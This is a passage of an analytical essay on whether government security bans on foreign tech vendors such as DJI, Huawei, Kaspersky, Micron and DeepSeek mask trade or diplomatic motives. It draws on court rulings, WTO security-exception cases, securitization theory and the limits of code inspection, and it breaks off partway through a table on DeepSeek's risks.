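Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 both got part of what they sought. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, upheld the Pentagon's finding that DJI receives Chinese government help. A state planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, which a news article reported enjoy tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan. DJI replied that this showed only that it was eligible, and its lawyers said it had never received anything through the scheme. Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was getting the benefits, and that the lawyers' assertion couldn't rebut the Pentagon's evidence.

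DJI also asked why the Pentagon hadn't listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said were recognised centres too. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had never considered those companies and didn't have to look for similar cases before listing anyone. That is a sensible legal rule, because otherwise the first company on any list could always get off it. Someone interested in motive might still want to know why officials looked at DJI but not the others.

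DJI won on a different point. The Pentagon had also said that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out all of that section except the heading. The district judge had upheld the finding based on other parts of the report and the Pentagon lawyers' arguments. Garcia ruled that a court may judge an agency only by the reasons the agency gave, since the blacked-out reasons might have had nothing to do with the ones the lawyers offered. He sent the issue back to the district judge, who can read the classified version.

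Hesai won on procedure in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, where Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The Pentagon said that a warned company might hide its ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. But Hesai was already on the list when the Pentagon made this decision, so it had known of officials' interest for months. The ruling left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure, and didn't address whether the evidence was good enough.

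A week before the DJI ruling, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he found that the company would probably win because all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient.

The 2021 winners and the 2025 losers got different results mostly because Congress had changed what the Pentagon had to prove. Lei Jun's award and DJI's recognition are fairly similar, since the Chinese state gives out both honours by the hundred. But the issue under the old law was military control, which the award did not show, while the new law counts subsidies, which came with DJI's recognition. The Pentagon also prepared its later cases better. Still, WuXi's success shows that officials can fail even under the broader law when they get their facts wrong.

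### Evidence is not motive

An obvious objection to using these cases as a guide to pretext is that Contreras did not find that the Pentagon had lied about Xiaomi, and Garcia did not find that it was sincere about DJI. The census and clearance rulings, by contrast, did address whether the government's stated reason was its real one.

| Decision | Did the evidence support it? | Was the stated reason genuine? |
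|---|---|---|
| Citizenship question (2019) | Yes | No |
| Xiaomi and Luokung listings (2021) | Probably not | Not decided |
| Zaid's clearance (2025) | Government gave no explanation | Probably retaliation |
| WuXi AppTec listing (2026) | Probably not | Not decided |
| DJI: Chinese government help (2026) | Yes | Not decided |
| DJI: contribution to defence industry (2026) | Sent back | Not decided |
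| Hesai listing (2026) | Not decided | Not decided |

The objection is correct that the two tests can give different answers, and the justices divided this way in the census case. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, Justice Breyer and three colleagues would have ruled against Ross even if his reason had been genuine, because the evidence indicated the question would make the citizenship data less accurate. Roberts thought the evidence was adequate but the reason was false.

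Testing the evidence has some value for judging motive. Officials who really fear a vendor usually leave documents that explain why, so the absence of such documents makes another motive more likely, though haste can also explain it. The test also stops some pretextual bans without anyone having to prove a lie, which helps a company that can't obtain the minister's emails.

A mismatch between the stated reason and the record is stronger evidence of pretext than a match is of sincerity. A ministry that wanted to protect domestic drone makers could have listed DJI on the same evidence of subsidies. Officials can also strengthen a weak file later. After Hesai sued over its first listing in 2024, government lawyers concluded that they couldn't win, according to a Financial Times report cited in WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DOD Relief*. That October the Pentagon cancelled the listing and immediately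 issued a new one with more reasons and evidence. It may have been correcting an honest mistake, or it may have wanted Hesai on the list and looked for better grounds, as Ross's policy director did. The judges didn't need to decide which. Advance notice may help outsiders tell the difference, because a company's reply and the Pentagon's handling of it will leave more documents to compare.

The retaliation test can expose a bad motive behind a well-documented ban, but only if the government punished the company for protected speech. A vendor that suspects officials banned it to help a domestic competitor has to challenge the evidence instead. Under a law as broad as the one behind the current list, that may mean disputing whether a subsidy was ever paid.

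## The case that security bans are tools of trade and foreign policy

Officials often state the trade and diplomatic motives behind security bans openly, although judges who defer to officials and judges who test their reasons both treat these as motives an official would want to hide. In June 2026 China's Commerce Ministry barred Chinese firms from exporting dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American companies, including drone makers and rare-earth miners. According to AP's *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (2026), the ministry said it was protecting national security and also responding to Washington's "wrongful expansion" of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

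A third view holds that using security bans for trade and foreign policy is normal, and that it is a mistake to look for a separate "real" motive. States count economic strength and diplomatic position as part of their security, so an official who bans a vendor to gain a bargaining advantage may see no difference between that and protecting the country. The United States has also bargained over ZTE, the sale of TikTok and licences to export AI chips. On this view, it is more useful to ask what the security label lets officials do and what they gain by using it.

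### What the word "security" unlocks

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of what happens when a government calls something a security issue, a process they named securitization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025), a speaker presents an issue as an immediate threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can use emergency measures it could not otherwise justify. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* says that Buzan and his colleagues compared the declaration to naming a ship or making a promise, because in each case saying the words changes something.

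Suppose an industry minister wants to keep out a foreign router maker to help a domestic one. Through trade policy, he would need a tariff or a subsidy, which parliament has to approve and trade treaties may forbid. But if he declares the foreign routers a threat to the country's networks, a procurement law may let him exclude the company within a week, without a hearing.

Stritzel (2007) thought scholars had only begun to turn securitization into a comprehensive theory of security. Its weak point is the audience, since with vendor bans it is often unclear whom the official has to convince. Congress accepted the general danger when it passed laws like section 3252, so a defence secretary who applies one to a particular company has hardly anyone left to persuade.

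A government can securitize a real danger, so securitization does not always involve pretext. The theory explains why officials with different aims all have a reason to use the word "security".

### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why such powers are worth having. It starts from the observation that many global networks grow unevenly, until most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can collect information from the traffic. It can also shut an opponent out, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks send each other to move money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union,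 which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

Chips and chip-design software also have hubs, several of them American. A frontier model available only through an American company's servers could become another. If Commerce cuts a foreign company off from such a hub and then offers to restore access on certain conditions, it isn't necessarily hiding its motives. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, includes a "bargaining advantage" in the definition of that term.

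The theory fits some bans better than others. When a government forbids its own agencies to buy a foreign router, the maker can still sell elsewhere, so the ban doesn't exploit a chokepoint, though the government may be trying to escape one.

### Trade law and the security label

If a government could pass off any import barrier as a security measure, its promises in trade treaties would mean very little. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits barriers to trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its Article XXI contains the security exception. The article, as reprinted by the Jean Monnet Program, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time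 of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long held that each state decides for itself what its essential security requires. The law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* (2023) describes the US position that a WTO panel, the small tribunal that hears a dispute, may not question any action a member considers necessary for that purpose. No panel had to rule on that claim for about seventy years.

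The first ruling came in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia answered that Article XXI put the matter beyond review. In *Russia: Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, meaning armed conflict or a serious crisis rather than an ordinary political or economic dispute. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security one. The panel also required the measure to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests, a phrase quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019).

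Russia passed easily because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the panel did not find the limits too remote from it to be security measures. But *Separating the Political from the Economic*, by the trade scholars Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, found "obvious economic motivations" for the limits and questioned whether Russia had acted in good faith. One set took effect on 1 January 2016, the same day as Ukraine's free-trade agreement with the European Union.

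A panel applied the same test in *Saudi Arabia: Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), under a matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property treaty. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate service called beoutQ was showing the channels of the Qatari sports broadcaster beIN. The panel accepted that the rift was an emergency and that measures keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly be part of a policy of ending all dealings with Qataris. But it saw no connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute the pirates, who were also hurting rights holders from other countries.

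The United States lost for a different reason. In 2018 President Trump put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium under section 232, a US law on imports that threaten national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), American lawyers told the panels that an "emergency in international relations" could include trouble in "commercial or trade relations". The Third World Network reported that all four panels found in December 2022 that there had been no war or emergency of the kind the article requires.

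| Measure | Was there an emergency? | Could the measure plausibly protect security? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian transit limits (2019) | Yes | Yes | WTO members adopted the ruling |
| Saudi measures that kept beIN from hiring lawyers (2020) | Yes | Yes | Saudi Arabia appealed the ruling; Qatar dropped the dispute in 2022 |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ (2020) | Yes | No | Same appeal, same end |
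| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | The panels did not need to decide | The US said it would appeal, and kept the tariffs |

Only the ruling that the defending government won outright took legal effect. Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so a losing government can appeal into what FXEmpire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* calls a "legal void", and the ruling never binds it. According to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the Biden administration used the tariffs it had inherited to extract import quotas from partners such as the EU.

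China had meanwhile answered the metal tariffs with duties of its own. It argued that the tariffs were really "safeguards", a form of temporary protection against surging imports to which trading partners may respond in kind. In effect, China was claiming that the security rationale was a pretext. A panel rejected the argument in 2023, holding that the rules on safeguards didn't apply because the United States had imposed the tariffs as security measures. It was the first American win after four losses, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. Although the security rationale had failed to justify the tariffs, it still defeated China's argument for retaliating.

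A government fails a minimum test like this if it has no emergency to point to, or if it can't connect its measure to the emergency it has. A government with a real emergency can pass while also pursuing a second aim, as Russia did if Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen are right. The test in *Trump v. Hawaii* has the same gap, because the government only needed a security reason that could explain the policy.

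### Micron, printers and firewalls

Chinese bans on American technology reverse the usual roles, with Beijing citing security and Americans alleging pretext.

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of memory chips sold there by the American company Micron. Its notice cited the protection of critical infrastructure and national security. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), which translated the notice, remarked on how little it revealed. In May the regulator announced that Micron's products had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the company. The ban could cover sectors from telecoms to transport and finance, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.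 The regulator cited "serious potential network security issues" but did not say what they were, as JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) noted.

A US Commerce Department spokesperson said China's claims that Micron posed a national security risk had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Outsiders suspected retaliation mainly because of the timing. Fox Business' *China slaps restrictions on US company over 'national security' risks* noted that the review came shortly after the United States and Japan announced new curbs on chipmaking technology for Chinese firms. Experts quoted in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said the ban was an individual case and did not target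 any country.

The timing is decent evidence of retaliation. The missing details are weaker evidence, since American agencies also withhold the evidence behind their findings. Nobody outside the regulator has seen anything like the emails that exposed the pretext for the census question, so the Micron case can't be settled from the published record.

Beijing has since grown more open about its reasons. On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Ministry responded to recent American measures by tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and barring Chinese organisations from dealing with seven American entities, including a testing company that had helped the FCC. It also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers with foreign software, the first of its kind. In Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026), a ministry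 spokesperson listed that investigation among the countermeasures and, in the same statement, accused the FCC of having "overstretched the concept of national security". The consultancy Trivium China thought it rare for Chinese officials to name the US actions they were responding to.

It is hard to call China's printer investigation a pretext, because the ministry openly included an industrial aim alongside the security one. Investigators will examine how the imports affect national security and how well Chinese manufacturers could meet demand, according to Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026).

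The next day the internet regulator opened a review of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. China Daily's *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity Review Office, which had also reviewed Micron, was conducting it. This time the official statement cited only security. The only link to the dispute is the timing, so the evidence that the review was retaliation is weaker than it is for the printers.

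On the day of the June export ban, China's Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying from 46 American companies, including units of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and gave no reason, AP reported. Chinese ministries can't have been buying much from American arms makers, so the order removed almost no risk and was more likely meant as a diplomatic message.

BNP Paribas thought China was starting to copy Washington's tactics, according to *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). In a Reuters analysis that ThePrint carried in April, Joe Mazur of Trivium China said China's build-up of economic powers followed the logic "if you want peace, prepare for war."

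The US government now makes the same complaint about China that China used to make about the US. On 30 November 2026 three US agencies warned American firms about six new Chinese decrees. One lets the state license a protected foreign chip design without its owner's consent in a national emergency. The agencies wrote, "China will claim that these are routine measures; they are not" (Stan 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). American lawyers had argued at the WTO that each state decides for itself what counts as an emergency.

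### Leverage and danger together

Evidence that a ban served as leverage doesn't show that the danger was invented. Farrell and Newman's theory gives a reason to expect leverage and real danger together, because a hub that gives one state leverage is a real danger to everyone who depends on it. After the United States cut Huawei off from American suppliers, a Chinese railway or bank had good reason to worry about running on American chips. Beijing could have both wanted to punish Washington and feared relying on Micron.

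A government may also have sincere security concerns about several vendors but act against one only when it wants to retaliate. Its choice of company would then still be based on security, even though the timing was not. The order against Lockheed Martin doesn't fit this explanation, but a review of Palo Alto Networks could, since its products run on customers' networks and protect them.

This view is right that a trade motive is often neither hidden nor improper, but it goes too far when it dismisses motive altogether. It fits disputes between rival states, which no court can reliably bind. A company that says its own government punished it for speaking can go to a court that can bind that government, and the First Amendment has no exception for punishments that are useful in diplomacy. Governments also lose credibility when they use the national security label loosely. If Washington asks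 an ally to give up cheap Huawei equipment, the ally will want to know whether the warning is about spying or the next round of trade talks.

A government's later conduct can help to show whether it acted for security or for trade and foreign policy reasons. China's printer investigation is due to finish by August 2027, unless the ministry extends it. The ministry has also demanded that Washington revoke the measures that provoked the investigation. If Beijing drops the investigation in exchange, that would suggest it was a bargaining tool, because the printers would be no safer than before.

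## Is a vendor's exposure to a foreign government enough? Huawei, Kaspersky and DeepSeek

Governments have banned Huawei's network equipment and Kaspersky's antivirus software without publicly proving that either company spied for anyone. They rely on structural exposure, the risk that comes from a vendor's position, such as a foreign government's legal power over it. The hypothetical ministry that dropped a probably innocent router maker reasoned the same way, and anyone who accepts its calculation will see such a ban as ordinary prudence.

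But every Chinese company is always subject to Chinese law, so an official who wants to ban one for some other purpose can always cite its exposure to the Chinese government. Exposure alone also doesn't explain why a government banned one Chinese company and not another, or why it acted after earlier declining to. People who want courts to test official reasons therefore ask for a more specific reason, while those who see security bans as tools of trade policy expect officials to cite exposure whenever it suits them.

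### The House committee and Huawei

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter denying that its equipment was a danger to the United States and inviting the government to investigate the company. That November the House Intelligence Committee began an inquiry into Huawei and ZTE that did Huawei lasting harm. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, concluded in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications* that the two companies "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". They urged federal agencies and contractors to keep both companies' equipment out of their systems, and private network operators to buy from other vendors.

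Their argument was mostly about opportunity. Chinese hackers were already stealing from American companies on a large scale. A firm that designs, builds and services network equipment has many chances to hide something in it, and Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to help if the state asked. If their executives refused, the intelligence services could recruit a technician instead. Because of that possibility, neither company could answer the charge by showing that it behaved honestly.

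The committee learned much less about what the companies had done. Its staff interviewed executives in Shenzhen and its members held a public hearing, but neither company supplied internal documents in response to a written request. ZTE said answering questions about its internal affairs could make it criminally liable under China's state secrets laws. Rogers and Ruppersberger accepted that the companies' failure to provide evidence "alone does not prove wrongdoing", but they still counted that failure against the companies. ZTE's excuse is better evidence of exposure than of spying, because it suggests that Beijing could decide what the company told a foreign legislature. The committee did not check the equipment for every flaw, which was beyond its expertise, and it put further evidence in a classified annex.

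The committee was also concerned about trade, and one of its five recommendations was that Congress and enforcement agencies should investigate unfair trade practices in the Chinese telecoms industry, especially Beijing's financial support for key companies. Two weeks later, *China Cyber Threat* (Scissors and Bucci, 2012), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, backed important parts of the committee's work but warned Congress not to use it as "an excuse for protectionism".

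### What British inspectors found

Britain had let Huawei into its networks and tried to manage the risk by inspecting its products. In November 2010 the company opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Engineers with the clearance that intelligence officers need examined the products there for the authorities and the network operators. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

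In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. HCSEC had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that outsiders could reach. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan and had no confidence that the company could carry one out.

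The NCSC attributed the flaws to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. It noted that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The board, including the Huawei executive, agreed on the text unanimously and saw no need for a confidential annex.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, replied that the board had confirmed that there were no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways in, in the company's equipment, according to Huawei (2019). The board didn't go that far. The inspectors had examined source code, the form of a program that people can read. Equipment runs a binary, which other software makes from the source code and which people can barely read. To be sure that British networks were running the same program, the inspectors had to build the binary themselves and compare it with Huawei's. They tried this with four products, but Huawei's build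 process was too disorderly to allow it at any useful scale. The company used obsolete tools, left debris from old builds on its machines and mixed several versions of the same component. So the inspectors could explain the flaws they had found, but they couldn't be sure that the equipment ran the code they had read.

Eight years of close inspection had produced no public evidence of sabotage, which counts in Huawei's favour. But the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term, which counts against the company. The NCSC thought that inspection was working, since it had exposed the defects, and that Britain should continue it.

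Rogers and Ruppersberger predicted some of these difficulties in 2012. They argued that testers examine one version of a product in one configuration, while vendors keep changing it and customers install it differently. They thought finding every accidental flaw in a complex product was a monumental task, and finding the ones a clever insider had planted was virtually impossible. They also doubted that a vendor would pay for an honest test of its own products. The Banbury inspectors' work confirmed the technical worries but not the doubt about honesty, since they harshly criticized Huawei, which owned the building.

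### The American bans in court

By then Washington had moved from advice to bans. In December 2017 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment for its nuclear and homeland defence missions. Section 889 of the annual defence law, passed in August 2018, bars all federal agencies from buying systems in which the two companies' equipment is a substantial or essential part. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with firms that use such systems.

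Unlike these laws, the Commerce Department's decision to put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 rested on alleged conduct. The department cited criminal charges, which Huawei denied, that the company had evaded American sanctions on Iran. Those charges had little to do with whether Huawei's routers were safe. President Trump had said in December 2018 that he might intervene in the related case against Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, if it helped him get a trade deal.

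Huawei challenged section 889 as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019), this was the company's main argument. A judge in Texas rejected it in February 2020.

Huawei's best evidence of an intent to punish it was comments by senators. One said the only fitting punishment for the company was the "death penalty", meaning putting it out of business in the United States. Mazzant (2020), in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*, called such comments concerning but held that a few senators do not speak for Congress. He also pointed out that Section 889 fell well short of what they wanted. Huawei could still sell to every private buyer in the country, the law exempted equipment that cannot route or read traffic, and the Director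 of National Intelligence could waive the ban.

The lack of proof against Huawei helped the government. A bill of attainder declares someone guilty, and Mazzant noted that the House committee had made no explicit finding of wrongdoing, so Congress had not convicted anyone. A law that accused Huawei of espionage would have been easier to attack under the Constitution's Bill of Attainder Clause, although critics treat a ban without proof of misconduct as suspicious.

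Huawei objected that section 889 does not state a purpose, and that Congress had dropped the security findings that appeared in earlier drafts. Mazzant let the government's lawyers supply the purpose, which he checked against the warnings Congress had received. The court in the DJI case refused to let the Pentagon's lawyers do this, because agencies have to justify their decisions and Congress usually doesn't have to. Mazzant also accepted that the law could protect networks by making the equipment market more diverse. That is a reasonable security aim, but a government that wanted to help Huawei's competitors could give the same reason.

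A second case concerned the FCC, which in November 2019 barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on anything made by a company it designates as a security threat, and provisionally named Huawei and ZTE. In *Huawei Technologies USA, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission*, Duncan (2021) upheld the rule for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He wrote that Huawei's challenge to the FCC's competence to judge national security "gives us pause", but was satisfied that agencies with more expertise had advised the FCC.

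The FCC put the cost of the rule at no more than $960 million. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented a disruption worth 0.005 per cent of the $20.5 trillion American economy, or about $1 billion. It did not estimate how likely the rule was to do so, though the rule's value depends on that likelihood. If an attack through Huawei's equipment would cost $100 billion, for example, the rule would be worth $960 million only if it cut the chance of the attack by about one percentage point. Huawei complained that there was no hard evidence of any benefit. Duncan replied, "That is true", but held that the law did not require hard data about benefits that are so difficult to measure.

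Critics objected that other suppliers also buy parts or manufacture in China. The FCC replied only that Huawei and ZTE were a unique threat, which Duncan called "off-point", but he excused this because the criticism would not have changed the rule. Critics also suggested banning dangerous kinds of equipment from any maker and leaving Huawei's harmless products alone. The FCC answered that a hostile maker can hide malware in any product, and that carriers and auditors would find a ban by company name easier to follow. Duncan thought the FCC had the better argument here, "if just barely".

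Duncan did not decide whether the FCC was right to designate Huawei, because the court had put that challenge on hold. The two rulings establish that Congress and the FCC could lawfully act on a vendor's exposure to a foreign government, but neither judge had to decide how great the danger was.

### Britain's change of mind

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei's exposure to the Chinese government was a reason to limit the company but not to ban it. It kept Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent (Reuters, *US judge rejects Huawei challenge to federal law restricting its business*, 2020). On 14 July it reversed that decision and ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

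The government's explanation was a May 2020 US Commerce Department rule that stopped chip factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the agency could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

Nothing published suggests that Britain had found new evidence of spying. The HCSEC Oversight Board's next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), covered 2019 and again offered limited assurance, but said this "does not suggest that UK networks are more vulnerable than last year". The board attributed the delay in publishing partly to the work of analysing American sanctions. It also said it had had no input into the 2020 policy decisions, so the people who knew most about Huawei's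 code had not, as a board, asked for the change.

Britain was also under political pressure to ban Huawei. Washington had been urging its allies to drop the company, and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against the January policy in a March vote. China imposed a security law on Hong Kong at the end of June. On the day of the British announcement, Trump said he had talked many countries out of using Huawei.

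The sanctions explain the timing of the measure well, but they explain its scope less well. The government told operators to remove 5G equipment that they had installed before the new rule and that contained the old chips, yet it let them keep Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment. Ministers could answer that 5G networks would need new Huawei parts for years and that operators would replace much of the older equipment anyway. The government's motives were probably mixed, with a real engineering problem and a strong diplomatic reason to take it seriously.

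A product whose parts have just changed is harder to vouch for, whoever forced the change, so the NCSC's reason for the ban can be true even though American officials created the problem it cited. A sceptic might still say that Britain was carrying out American policy. The January decision also shows that the British government, which already knew about Chinese law and Huawei's poor engineering, had not thought exposure to the Chinese government was enough for a ban.

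### Kaspersky and the master key

Antivirus software needs far more access than a typical program. It reads the files on a computer, often sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis, and accepts a constant stream of updates. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing Kaspersky's products. Jeanette Manfra, a department official, later told Congress that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept communications crossing Russian networks. She also cited the broad access that Kaspersky's software had, like all antivirus software. Another witness testified that Russia could exploit that access without the company's knowledge.

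In December Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government and to all of Kaspersky's products and services. The company sued, again alleging a bill of attainder. Kaspersky Lab (2018) told the court that it had never been convicted of a crime, and that Homeland Security officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence it had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

The most damaging public allegation came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had stolen National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer after identifying them through Kaspersky's software. The company said that its software had copied the files automatically because they contained hacking tools, and that it had deleted them without passing them to anyone. Kaspersky's own account supports part of the government's argument, because it shows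 that antivirus software can send secret files to its maker's servers even if nobody intends it to.

Kaspersky lost in the trial court, where the judge reasoned that the security of federal networks depends on the government's ability to act quickly against perceived threats (*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018). The appeals court agreed. In its decision, which has the same title, Tatel (2018) called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive" and wrote that Congress need not wait for a threat to do provable harm before acting.

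Tatel's method is useful for judging pretext because it treats a mismatch between a law's burden and its purpose as evidence, not as a fault in itself. A judge identifies the law's purpose, weighs the burden on the company, and asks whether the burden is so excessive that the purpose looks like a "smokescreen". Kaspersky proposed several milder laws, such as one that expired after a time, or one that let the company keep its federal customers if it stopped operating in Russia. Tatel thought each would either protect federal computers less or help the company very little. Other technology firms also did business in Russia, but he found that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky as the most urgent case because the experts had warned about Kaspersky and not the others.

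The judge did not decide whether the warnings about Kaspersky were true. He used the congressional hearings only as a record of what legislators had heard. He also dismissed the company's separate lawsuit against the Homeland Security directive, because Congress's ban would still have shut the company out if it had won. The courts therefore never examined the merits of the department's evidence.

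Tatel relied on the fact that the government had given up only its own use of the software and everyone else could still buy it. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned new sales to anyone in the United States from 20 July, and updates from 29 September. The department again cited Russia's power over the company and the access its software has, and concluded that no safeguard would be enough. Kaspersky replied that it had offered to let an outside party verify its products, and that the department had acted on the political climate and theoretical concerns. The company then closed its American business.

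The 2018 ruling gives little support to the 2024 ban, because a government can stop using a product as any customer can, but to forbid private citizens to use it, it must explain why they can't decide for themselves. The best explanation is that some users run hospitals or power stations, and that access to millions of home computers would be valuable to Russian intelligence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moscow also became more likely to use whatever power it had over Kaspersky. A change like that can explain why a government acts on a long-standing exposure when it does.

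Germany acted on the same reasoning but issued only a non-binding warning. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, its Federal Office for Information Security advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The agency argued that Russia could force a Russian company to attack its customers, or use the company without its knowledge. Kaspersky called the warning political and asked the courts to stop it.

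An administrative court in Cologne refused Kaspersky's request in April, and so did the higher court in Münster, which reasoned that software with such wide access is a security gap once users can't trust its maker. In June the Federal Constitutional Court rejected Kaspersky's complaint because the company had not yet finished its case in the ordinary courts. These were rulings on urgent applications, not final judgments.

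Bayerischer Rundfunk and Der Spiegel later reported, based on the agency's internal files, that political considerations had played a large part in the warning. That weakens any claim that the agency had found a technical flaw. It does less to weaken the reason the agency gave, because the likelihood that Russia would attack German computers was partly a political question.

### What an inspection can settle

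To answer the argument about exposure, Kaspersky had promised in 2017 to let outsiders review its source code, and in 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could read the code. Visitors could also rebuild the software and compare it with the version on sale, which the Banbury inspectors had been unable to do with Huawei's products at any scale. The company also moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Switzerland.

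| Question | What inspection can tell a buyer |
|---|---|
| Is the software careless? | A good deal. The Banbury inspectors found hundreds of problems |
| Is the inspected code the code in use? | Yes, if inspectors can rebuild the program and get a matching result |
| Did someone plant a hidden flaw? | It may find one, but it can't prove that there are none |
| Will the next update be safe? | Nothing, until the update arrives |
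| Could a foreign government force the vendor to help? | Nothing, because the answer depends on law and politics |

Updates are the main weakness of inspection. Even if an inspector spends a month in Zurich and finds the software clean, Russian intelligence could order the company a week later to attack one customer through an update the inspector has never seen. A cautious buyer could test each update before installing it, which may be practical for a router. But antivirus software that goes without updates for a week misses that week's viruses, so the buyer would lose much of the protection it paid for.

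A vendor's exposure to a foreign government is therefore a stronger reason to ban a product that depends on its maker every day than one that a buyer can keep using unchanged. Moving data to Switzerland helps against interception in Russia, but it doesn't help if Russian authorities can still pressure the people who write the code. Still, a government that rejects every safeguard should be able to say which danger each one leaves open. If it can't, its refusal to consider them is some evidence that security was not the only reason for the ban.

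### DeepSeek on its own servers and on yours

Buyers can keep a copy of some AI models that the vendor cannot change. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could use through its app or download and run. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred its products from government devices.

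For users of the app, the argument is much the same as for Kaspersky, because they send their questions and documents to a company that Chinese authorities can order to hand them over. DeepSeek had also broken privacy rules. South Korea's privacy regulator found that it had sent users' personal data abroad without their consent, including the text of their questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The finding is not proof of spying, but it is more specific than anything the House committee published about Huawei's equipment.

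Once people download the model, DeepSeek can't see what they do with it, and the company can't change their copy or switch it off. If the computer running the model has no internet connection, no data reaches anyone in China, but some risks remain.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain the user's data | Yes | No, if the machine sends nothing out |
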